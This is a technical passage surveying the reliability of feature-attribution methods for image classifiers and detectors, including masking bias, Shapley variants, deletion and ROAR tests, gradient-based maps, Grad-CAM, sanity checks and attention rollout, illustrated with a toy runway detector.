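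The runway detector from the masking examples, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), shows how much the replacement value can affect an explanation. With both inputs at 1 and a replacement value of 0, the runway and the simulator artefact each have a Shapley value of 0.5. If the analyst instead uses 0.5, which is like choosing mid-grey over black, masking both inputs gives f = 1 − max(0, 1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 1, the same as masking neither. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values then all assign zero to both inputs, wrongly suggesting that the detector uses neither. For any replacement value c between 0 and 0.5, each Shapley value is 0.5 − c, so an analyst can obtain any value from 0.5 down to 0 without changing the detector.

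### What masked images do to a network

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed 16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a small vision transformer. When they blacked out some squares of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. When they blacked out a random half of every photograph, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated categories, such as "maze" and "carton". Filling the squares with the average colour or random colours had similar effects. Blurring them caused less bias but also removed less information, since a person could still roughly identify the subject of a completely blurred photograph.

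The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours, and the resulting explanations agreed with each other little more than random ones would. They then masked the highest-ranked squares in an explanation and counted how often the prediction changed. Explanations made for ResNet-50 did no better on this test than random rankings or explanations made for the transformer.

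The pattern of the mask matters as well as its colour. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, blacked out increasing shares of each photograph and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all the shares. Removing squares at random gave an average of 0.18. Removing the most important squares first gave 0.34, although this should have lowered accuracy more. The likely reason is that scattered black squares look like a maze, whereas the important squares tend to form one block. A mask that exactly follows an object's outline can also reveal what the object is. When they covered sunglasses with a black or grey mask of the same shape, the network often still reported sunglasses. Cutting the mask into quarters and swapping the diagonally opposite ones removed this clue. An analyst who masks a pedestrian along the body's outline could therefore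 conclude that the detector relies on the background when it is responding to the silhouette.

In medicine, the bias can favour the more dangerous error. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as containing a tumour. After they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the output changed to "healthy" with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each category c on clean images, p(c), and on masked ones, q(c):

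bias = Σ_c q(c) · ln[q(c)/p(c)].

If a network classifies half of the clean scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. If the frequencies stay the same, the bias is 0. It is also 0 if the network mistakes equal numbers of tumours for healthy scans and healthy scans for tumours, because these errors cancel out.

### The network's behaviour and the information in the data

One remedy is to fill the masked region with content from many real images in turn and average the network's outputs. The analyst can take this content from any image, which is the interventional version, or only from images that match the part still visible, which is the conditional version, also called observational.

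Suppose half the simulator's images show a runway with the artefact (both inputs are 1) and half show neither (both are 0). The table compares the redundant runway detector with a sound one that ignores the artefact. Each cell gives the runway's Shapley value, then the artefact's.

| Detector | Replacement value 0 | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the runway: x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
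| Either input is enough: 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The conditional version gives the artefact a value of 0.25 even for the detector that ignores it, because the artefact always indicates a runway in these images and the method counts that information towards the artefact's value. The method therefore cannot distinguish the sound detector from the one with the shortcut.

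*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. The conditional version is true to the data, so it suits a scientist who wants to learn about the world through a model. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives the example of searching for genes that matter in a blood cancer. An assessor who wants to know what a particular detector will do needs the interventional version, which is true to the model.

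The drawback is that the interventional version runs the network on combinations that the data never contain. Some are irrelevant, such as a car's wheel in the middle of the sky. Others are what the assessor needs, such as a runway without the artefact, which never occurs in the simulator but occurs on every real approach. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), which calls this version "marginal", similarly suggests that regulators may want to know how a deployed model performs on hypothetical cases outside its data. It favours the conditional version where impossible combinations would unfairly penalise a model for failing to extrapolate.

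A bizarre output for a masked image still shows how the network responds to that image. ResNet-50 does classify the flatworm with black squares as a crossword puzzle. But the change in output does not measure what the covered squares contributed to the original output.

### Filling the hole with a generative model

Generative infilling (inpainting) uses a second network to fill the masked area with plausible content. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced LIME's plain colours with inpainted content and reported better explanations. Medical researchers have used infilling to remove tumours from scans and replace lesions with healthy tissue, according to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025).

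Realistic replacement content can restore the feature that the mask was meant to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if the analyst masks a dog's snout, the generator may paint another snout. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the analyst masks the snow, the generator paints more snow, so the output stays the same and the analyst misses the shortcut.

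The same would happen with the runway detector x₁x₂, which needs both the runway and the artefact. Replacing the artefact with 0 exposes the detector's dependence on it. But a generator trained on simulator images would redraw the line beside the visible runway, so the score would stay at 1 and the artefact's attribution would be 0. This infilling resembles the conditional version because the generator fits the replacement to its surroundings.

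Generative infilling works better when the analyst controls what the replacement shows, as in the scans where healthy tissue replaces a lesion. For the crossing detector, an engineer could have the generator replace the stripes with bare asphalt and check whether the pedestrian is still detected. Large areas remain difficult to infill. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) infills no more than half of an image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. The assessor also has to trust a second network that is as opaque as the first.

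### Removing content without replacing it

A vision transformer can leave out part of an image. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position, and its later layers can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore deleted the tokens for the masked patches and ran the transformer on the rest. It usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction changed, the new one was generally related to the old. LIME's explanations no longer depended on a replacement colour, and the transformer's own explanations did better than random ones in the masking test. The method cannot remove less than a whole patch, and it does not work with mask searches that need partly transparent pixels.

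Convolutional networks need a workaround for missing pixels, because their filters slide over a complete grid. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking (LayerMask), passes the mask through the network with the image. Before each layer's filters are applied, the method fills a narrow strip inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so the filters do not respond to a sharp edge. After the layer, a position counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible. With half of the 16-pixel squares removed at random, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. In the test where random black squares gave an average accuracy of 0.18, layer masking gave 0.58. Removing the most important squares first now reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

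*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, October 2025) leaves the image unchanged and switches off the activations that correspond to the masked region. For each position in a layer's grid, its program for convolutional networks, ConvAD, calculates the share of inputs that were visible. If that share is at or below a threshold τ, the program sets the activation to zero. The remaining positions form the mask for the next layer. When nothing is masked, the altered network provably gives the same outputs as the original, which LayerMask does not guarantee.

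Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three convolutional networks with 150 images from each of three datasets. For each image, they looked for a minimal set of pixels sufficient to keep the original category. Ordinary replacement values sometimes produced absurd sets, with one network still reporting an ibex or a platypus when no part of the animal was visible, whereas ConvAD's sets included part of it. No single replacement value was best for every network and dataset. The researchers then pasted each set of pixels onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the network still gave the original category. On average, ConvAD's sets did 30–40% better than those from other methods. But when the backgrounds were real photographs and the sets had to preserve at least 90% of the network's original confidence, the category stayed the same only about 20% of the time. The other half of the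 test used plain-coloured backgrounds, which are themselves unusual inputs, so high scores there are not conclusive evidence that ConvAD's sets are more faithful.

ConvAD does not fully avoid the choice of replacement either, because it sets activations to zero, which is a replacement value inside the network. However, units that cut off at zero often output it anyway. Information also leaks at the mask's edge. If a 3 by 3 filter covers three visible positions and six masked ones, the visible share is one third. At τ = 0, the setting used in the experiments, the activation stays on even though the masked content helped to produce it. A higher τ reduces the leak but also switches off parts that should remain visible. An assessor would need access to the network's internals to use ConvAD, and the current version works only on convolutional networks.

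Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the bias at the output with MCal, which replaces the network's raw category scores z with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete image. For three categories, this requires fitting only 12 numbers. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the network on masked inputs or changing its architecture. Fitting a separate correction for each share of the input masked worked even better. However, the explanation describes the corrected network, so it is direct evidence about the product only if the manufacturer also deploys the correction. The researchers also warn that a developer can exploit a network's behaviour on masked inputs to make its explanations look harmless.

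### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers also use masking to score heat maps from any method. In the deletion test, the program removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and plots the network's output at each step. The output should fall quickly if the map is faithful, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised both tests with RISE. Neither test requires a person to judge where the important pixels are, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that both curves depend on the replacement. For the redundant runway detector with a replacement value of 0.5, both curves are flat at 1, so every map gets the same score.

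Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 heat-map methods on over 2,000 photographs, using 11 kinds of replacement. The deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement, so a supplier could choose one that favours its own method. This can happen even with a model that only computes a weighted sum. Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 0.1 and 1. Setting an input to zero changes the output by weight times input, which is 0.3 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the weight on average, which is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the order reverses. Picard and colleagues proved that, for such models, zero replacement favours maps that multiply the gradient by the input, while noise favours maps of the gradient alone.

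The insertion ranking was more stable, but worryingly, this was because 80% of the insertion score, on average, came from images that the network represents very differently from real ones. The test starts with a completely replaced image, so a map scores well mainly by quickly restoring an image similar to real ones. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images.

None of the existing replacements removed information well without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues propose synthesising an image that brings the activations just before the last layer close to zero, and taking the replacement pixels from it. This gave a better compromise, but the doubts about whether networks process synthetic images in the same way as photographs also apply here.

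A medical experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026) trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions, then ran the deletion test on 116 samples with six variants of heat map. The table shows the area under the curve, where lower is better.

| Replacement | Random order | Six heat maps |
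|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 to 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 to 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 to 0.388 |
| None (the transformer ignores the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 to 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps look no better than random guessing. Black was outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and it did so much damage wherever it was placed that the order of masking hardly mattered. When the transformer ignores the masked patches instead, all six maps are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues consider this the most principled method. The study covers one network, which was right on only 57% of the test samples, so the ranking of the maps may not carry over to better networks.

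Some new methods are trained to do well on these tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a network that produces heat maps and learns directly from the deletion and insertion scores. Such a network could also learn which pixels confuse the classifier most when replaced, and these are not necessarily the pixels the classifier relied on. An assessor should therefore ask for scores computed with a replacement that was not used in training.

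### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a network on masked images so that the replacement falls within its training distribution. The test, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses the method under study to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. A new network is trained from random weights on the altered training images. If its accuracy falls sharply, the method has found pixels that carried information.

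"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests a method by replacing the pixels it ranks as most important, retraining the network on the altered images and measuring the drop in accuracy. It covers 18 methods and three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each. A control that removed 90% of the pixels at random shows why retraining is needed. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% on intact ImageNet photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones, but it was 63.5% after retraining on altered photographs. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar grey pixels and not from lost information. Three widely used gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings, while two that use the mean square or the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image did much better.

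Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the score then describes a new network rather than the original. For the sound runway detector, which ignores the artefact, a faithful heat map marks only the runway. If the tester removes the runway from every image and retrains, the new network can learn to use the artefact and reach the same accuracy, so ROAR would rate the faithful map as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone, so they test several removal levels. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset rather than of a particular model. In the terms used for Shapley values, ROAR is closer to being true to the data.

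The replacement can still leak information after retraining. Masking the pixels that a good map highlights on a pedestrian leaves a pedestrian-shaped hole, and a network trained on thousands of such holes can learn to recognise the shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that ROAR scores partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation. It advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommends also reporting how smooth the maps are.

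Later tests were designed to address the problems of using a fixed replacement value. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists two of them, ROAD and Eval-X, and proposes another. ROAD (remove and debias) fills in the removed pixels so that the image stays closer to the training data. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) still reports ROAD scores, alongside those from ordinary deletion with an average colour. The warning about data structure also applies to ROAD.

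Vision transformers may not need retraining. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with half of the patches removed from each image. The ResNet-50 then performed much better on masked images, but the transformer behaved much as before, because dropping tokens had already had little effect on it. An assessor can therefore run the deletion test on the transformer the manufacturer intends to deploy, rather than on a retrained substitute.

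## Heat maps computed from gradients and activations

Masking takes hundreds or thousands of runs per image, and its result depends on what replaces the masked region. A developer with access to a network's weights can often compute a heat map with one forward pass and one backward pass through the layers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed both approaches on the same images and networks. A plain gradient map took 32 milliseconds on average and an occlusion map 11 seconds. This speed makes gradient maps convenient for debugging, but whether they are also evidence depends on what information each method uses from the network.

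### The plain gradient

The simplest map gives pixel i the value |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which measures how fast the score f changes as that pixel changes. The backward pass used in training computes this gradient when extended to the input pixels. Simonyan and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in 2013.

An input can contribute to the score even when its gradient is zero, because the gradient measures only sensitivity to a small change. This happens in the redundant runway detector, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). In a clear simulator image, the runway x₁ and the artefact x₂ both equal 1, so 1 − x₁ − x₂ is −1 and the maximum is 0. A slight change to either input leaves the maximum at 0, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank, although the detector's score for a runway is 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*,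 used a network with this formula to illustrate the problem, which they call saturation.

Several variants are intended to improve these maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, which removes speckle but does not fix saturation. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each input, x₁ + x₂ would have to fall by seven standard deviations before either gradient became nonzero. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at each unit during the backward pass and produces crisp, edge-like maps. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, which can make the attribution jump. For a single unit that computes max(0, x − 10), the attribution jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x passes 10, although the output barely changes.

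### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

By the chain rule, the score changes along this path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Adding up that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the score, so

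Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x̄).

This property is called completeness. A program approximates the integral with a sum over tens of steps, and a developer can use completeness to check that there are enough steps.

For the runway detector with a baseline of (0, 0), the path passes through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so the integrals give the runway and the artefact 0.5 each. These attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, and happen to equal the Shapley values. The two methods differ in fog. At (0.4, 1), integrated gradients give the runway 0.29 and the artefact 0.71, whereas the Shapley values are 0.2 and 0.8, although both pairs add up to 1.

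Another detector computes min(x₁, x₂), so it needs both inputs. The table includes an image in which the artefact is slightly clearer than the runway. Where a cell has two values, the first is the runway's attribution and the second is the artefact's.

| Detector and image | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Score lost when the artefact is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough, at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
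| Either input is enough, at (0.4, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.6 |
| Both are necessary, min(x₁, x₂), at (0.9, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 |

In the last row, all three methods assign the artefact a value of zero, yet the detector reports no runway when the artefact is removed. The runway is the smaller input along the whole path from the baseline to the image, so it alone determines the score there. A nonzero value from integrated gradients proves that the score depends on that input somewhere along the path, but a value of zero doesn't prove that the score is independent of the input. This is a problem for safety arguments, because developers often want to rely on the zeros to claim, for example, that the detector ignores the background.

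The baseline can also hide important pixels. If x̄ is black, the factor xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a pedestrian's black coat gets no attribution even if the detector relies on it.

The 2017 paper also argued that its method was the only one to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms. Others found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave corrected versions of the claim. Axioms can therefore single out integrated gradients, but the method also satisfies those axioms in the last row of the table.

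### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back through the network layer by layer. In its basic rule, a unit with inputs aⱼ and weights wⱼ passes to input j the share

aⱼwⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖ

of its own relevance. A unit with a relevance of 2, whose two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The aim is that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output score, which practitioners call conservation. LRP reads both weights and activations. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules nevertheless amount to gradient × input, apart from a scaling factor and adjustments for numerical stability. For the runway detector in a clear image they therefore give both inputs zero, and the score goes to the constant 1 in the formula.

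DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, propagates differences from a reference image instead. With (0, 0) as the reference, the expression 1 − x₁ − x₂ falls from 1 to −1 in the clear image, and each input contributes −1 to this change of −2. After the cut-off at zero, the value falls only from 1 to 0, a change of −1. DeepLIFT multiplies each contribution by the ratio of the two changes, −1/−2 = 0.5, and the final minus sign makes the results positive, so each input gets 0.5 from a single backward pass.

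The same rule produces the spurious zero in the min(x₁, x₂) case. Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately to address this weakness. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) points out that DeepLIFT can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on a network's internal structure. This drawback matters more for certified products. Engineers routinely restructure trained networks to run on onboard hardware, so a map from the development version may not match one from the installed version even if all their outputs do.

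### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a set of activation grids Aᵏ, one per filter. The method averages the gradient of the category's score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and draws

max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ),

enlarged to the size of the image. If the "pedestrian" score rises with a filter that is active on legs and falls with one that is active on bicycles, the map shows the legs and cuts off the bicycle. The result is specific to a category and easy to read, but coarse. Many networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, so for a 224 by 224 image each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a distant pedestrian may occupy part of one cell.

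Grad-CAM can also saturate. If x₁ and x₂ are the average activations of two filters and the remaining layers compute the redundant detector, both weights are zero in the clear image, so the map is empty.

### PilotNet: testing a map by moving the road

One of the best-known driving studies, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), computed its heat maps from activations alone. It examined PilotNet, a convolutional network built by the chip company NVIDIA that steered a test car from a front camera. PilotNet had learnt from images paired with a human driver's steering, and its output was 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. To find the image regions that governed the steering, the researchers averaged the activations in each of the five convolutional layers, which left one grid per layer. They enlarged the top grid to the size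 of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. A region ends up bright only if it is active at every level.

The maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane lines, the lower edges of parked cars and, on an unmarked road, the grass verge, but not a crosswalk line running across the lane. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type the team believed was absent from the training data.

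But the calculation does not use the three fully connected layers that turn these features into a steering command. Replacing those layers with a program that always drove straight ahead would not change the maps. Sensible-looking maps were therefore no evidence about steering, so Bojarski and colleagues ran a separate experiment to get that evidence. They took the pixels above a brightness threshold, enlarged those regions by 30 pixels, and shifted them sideways while keeping the rest of the image fixed. Then they shifted only the rest, and finally the whole image. For each size of shift, they recorded the median change in 1/r over 200 images.

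Shifting the marked regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that, in a typical frame, the marked regions together contain most of the position information PilotNet uses to steer. The test also suits the task, since the steering should follow a lane that moves to the left.

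It establishes less about particular objects, because lane lines, cars and bushes all moved together. The margin also turns a line one pixel wide into a band of about 60 pixels, which includes a good deal of road surface. The study did not compare these regions with regions of equal size chosen by a simpler method, such as an edge detector, which might have done nearly as well. And a median over 200 images can be good even when the map fails on dozens of them.

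Bojarski and colleagues considered it a strength that PilotNet had learnt to use bushes along the road. Whether it is one depends on the operational design domain, because bushes do not always follow the lane. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later PilotNet, a research system that outputs a trajectory, so the 2017 measurements do not apply to it.

### Randomising the network

A heat map that depends on what a network has learnt should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the trained weights with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those from a network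 trained on the correct labels.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised, as they should. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but when the signs were kept, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost at once. Multiplying by the input makes the image itself visible in the map, so a reader may mistake the bird's outline for an explanation.

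In the aviation guidance document *CoDANN II*, Cima and colleagues describe both tests and conclude that applying explainability techniques blindly can create unjustified confidence, so developers need to set requirements for an explanation beforehand. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a car or aircraft uses.

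Critics accepted the principle but disputed what the tests measure. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. When a picture contains one centred object, a good map and a map from a random network may both outline it, so their similarity is not informative about the method. They built tasks in which the relevant region was known and was not a single centred object. In one, each image paired two small photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it marked the correct photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

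Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults in these tests. First, the usual similarity score is lowest for uncorrelated maps, so a method that outputs pure noise does very well, and gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past each layer, the output scores stayed correlated after some layers were randomised, so the maps should have stayed similar too.

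They supported this with an occlusion test that filled the hidden patches from a blurred copy of the image. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of the randomisation ranking. Filling patches with blurred content has its own problems, so the test does not settle which ranking is right.

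The randomisation checks are still worth running, because they take little compute and a map that stays the same when every weight is randomised cannot help with debugging. They work best when developers use their own network and images, use signed maps, and first confirm that randomisation changed the network's outputs. Passing is weak evidence in a map's favour, because noise would also pass.

### Shifting the input by a constant

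In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether a heat map can change when the network's behaviour does not. They added a constant m to every input and compensated by changing the first layer's bias from b₁ to b₂ = b₁ − w·m. The original and adjusted networks then have the same weights, outputs and gradients. In their experiment, one network took handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same digits with values from −1 to 0.

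Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both image codings, while gradient × input and LRP gave different ones. The integrated gradients maps matched when the baseline was a black image but differed when it was an image of zeros, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second.

The runway detector behaves the same way. If its inputs range from −1 to 0, the clear image becomes (0, 0). With a baseline of (0, 0), the path has no length, so both attributions are 0. With a baseline of (−1, −1), which means both features are absent, each attribution is 0.5, as before.

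Kindermans and colleagues then used a pattern as the constant instead of a single number. They added a checkerboard to every image and cancelled it in the bias, so the network's outputs did not change. The checkerboard still appeared in the integrated-gradients maps for every baseline they tried. They used the same method to produce the outline of a hand-drawn cat. A supplier could hide or invent evidence in this way.

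How serious the finding is depends on whether the fault lies in the method or in how it is used. Integrated gradients would pass if the baseline received the same shift as the images. The practical lesson is to define the baseline by what it depicts, such as a black frame or an empty road, and to check that the software still uses that picture after any change in preprocessing. LRP is harder to repair this way because its zero reference point is built into the basic rule. PatternAttribution, a variant that derives its reference from the data, did pass.

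### Attention maps and newer transformers

Vision transformers seem to offer a heat map for free. In each layer, every token gathers information from the others with attention weights that add up to 1, and many networks have a class token from which they read the final answer. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) · R_{L−1}, starting from R₀ = I.

Here A_L is the matrix of attention weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The identity matrix I represents the connection that carries each token forward unchanged. If the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.6 and patch B a weight of 0.4, one layer of rollout gives patch A 0.3, patch B 0.2 and the class token itself 0.5.

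The formula leaves out both the information the tokens pass on and the output. Patch A gets the higher value even if it sends only zeros. The map is also the same for every category, so it cannot show why a network reported a cyclist rather than a pedestrian. Several newer methods therefore weight the attention by the gradient of the chosen category. Poolpol and colleagues list Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout among them.

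Recent comparisons favour methods that use gradients. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) ran the deletion test twice on ImageNet photographs, once deleting the most important parts of the image first and once the least important. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. Rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, and two methods that use gradients 0.37 and 0.38. The paper's own method scored 0.38.

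The benchmark described at the start of this section tested 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs in which people had outlined the object. On the standard transformer ViT-B/16, the brightest point of the rollout map fell inside the object's bounding box 64% of the time. A random point would do so about 61% of the time, because the boxes are large. Rollout was also the method least affected by small changes to the image, but stability alone is not a good reason to choose a method, because a map that barely responds to anything will also be stable.

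Most current transformers are not of this standard type. Some restrict attention to local windows, some shrink the image between stages, and some replace the usual attention formula with a cheaper linear one. Rollout is undefined on six of the seven transformers in the benchmark because they have no class token. Grad-CAM runs on all of them, with very uneven results:

| Network | Grad-CAM: brightest point in the box | Grad-CAM: share of the map on the object |
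|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 93% | 56% |
| Swin-B (windowed attention) | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 55% | 27% |
| Random map | 61% | 18% |

The right-hand column uses the object's exact outline, and its scores are much lower. No gradient or Grad-CAM variant put more than 60% of its map on the object in any of the eight networks. Like the box test used for RISE, this test partly measures agreement with people. But when one method does very badly on an architecture where others do well, that is a reason to distrust the method on that architecture.

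Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods separately for each network. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. A manufacturer that validated its heat maps on an older convolutional detector has therefore learnt little about how they will work on its successor. A standard test of faithfulness, which correlates attributions with the change in output when pixels are altered, did not separate the methods either. Every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, well within the variation from image to image. The researchers used few repetitions to save time, so more repetitions might separate the methods better.

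LRP can fail unnoticed on these networks. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied existing transformer rules to five networks with several stages. Where a layer had no rule, the software used raw gradients, and the total relevance either shrank to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The maps still looked right because a map has a brightest point even when its values add up to zero. *HiLRP* fixes this by breaking attention and downsampling into four basic operations, each with a rule that conserves relevance. On EfficientViT, it put the brightest point inside the object's box 97% of the time, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM.

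The two papers share a first author but give different reasons for Grad-CAM's failure there. *HiLRP* attributes it to the lack of a final spatial grid. The benchmark paper reports a 7 by 7 grid with unusually flat activations, and this explanation seems more likely because its team checked the dimensions. Conservation lets a developer detect broken arithmetic, but it doesn't guarantee that the attributions will reveal an artefact. For the detector min(x₁, x₂), the attributions of 0.9 and 0 add up correctly but still hide the artefact.

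### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

That example illustrates a general limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered a user who sees only the attributions for one image and wants to know how the score would respond if one input changed by up to δ, for example whether it would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all.

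The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score on the baseline. It is linear if, for a network that merely adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. There are two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some probability of lying outside the range of ±δ. A black baseline normally meets this condition.
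- The family of possible networks is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Networks of moderate size with the cut-off at zero can represent such functions.

Suppose the user has any rule for deciding between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the attributions. Let the specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and the sensitivity its worst-case chance when the second is true. Then

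specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

The proof constructs two networks that behave differently near the image but have the same attribution. For an example with one input, let x be the contrast of a runway, with a current value of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. Detector A's score is 1.2x. Detector B's score rises as 2x until x = 0.4 and then falls at the same rate. Both score 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at the current value, so every complete method assigns the contrast an attribution of 0.6, even though slightly more contrast would raise A's score and lower B's. The plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, distinguishes the detectors because it is 1.2 for A and −2 for B.

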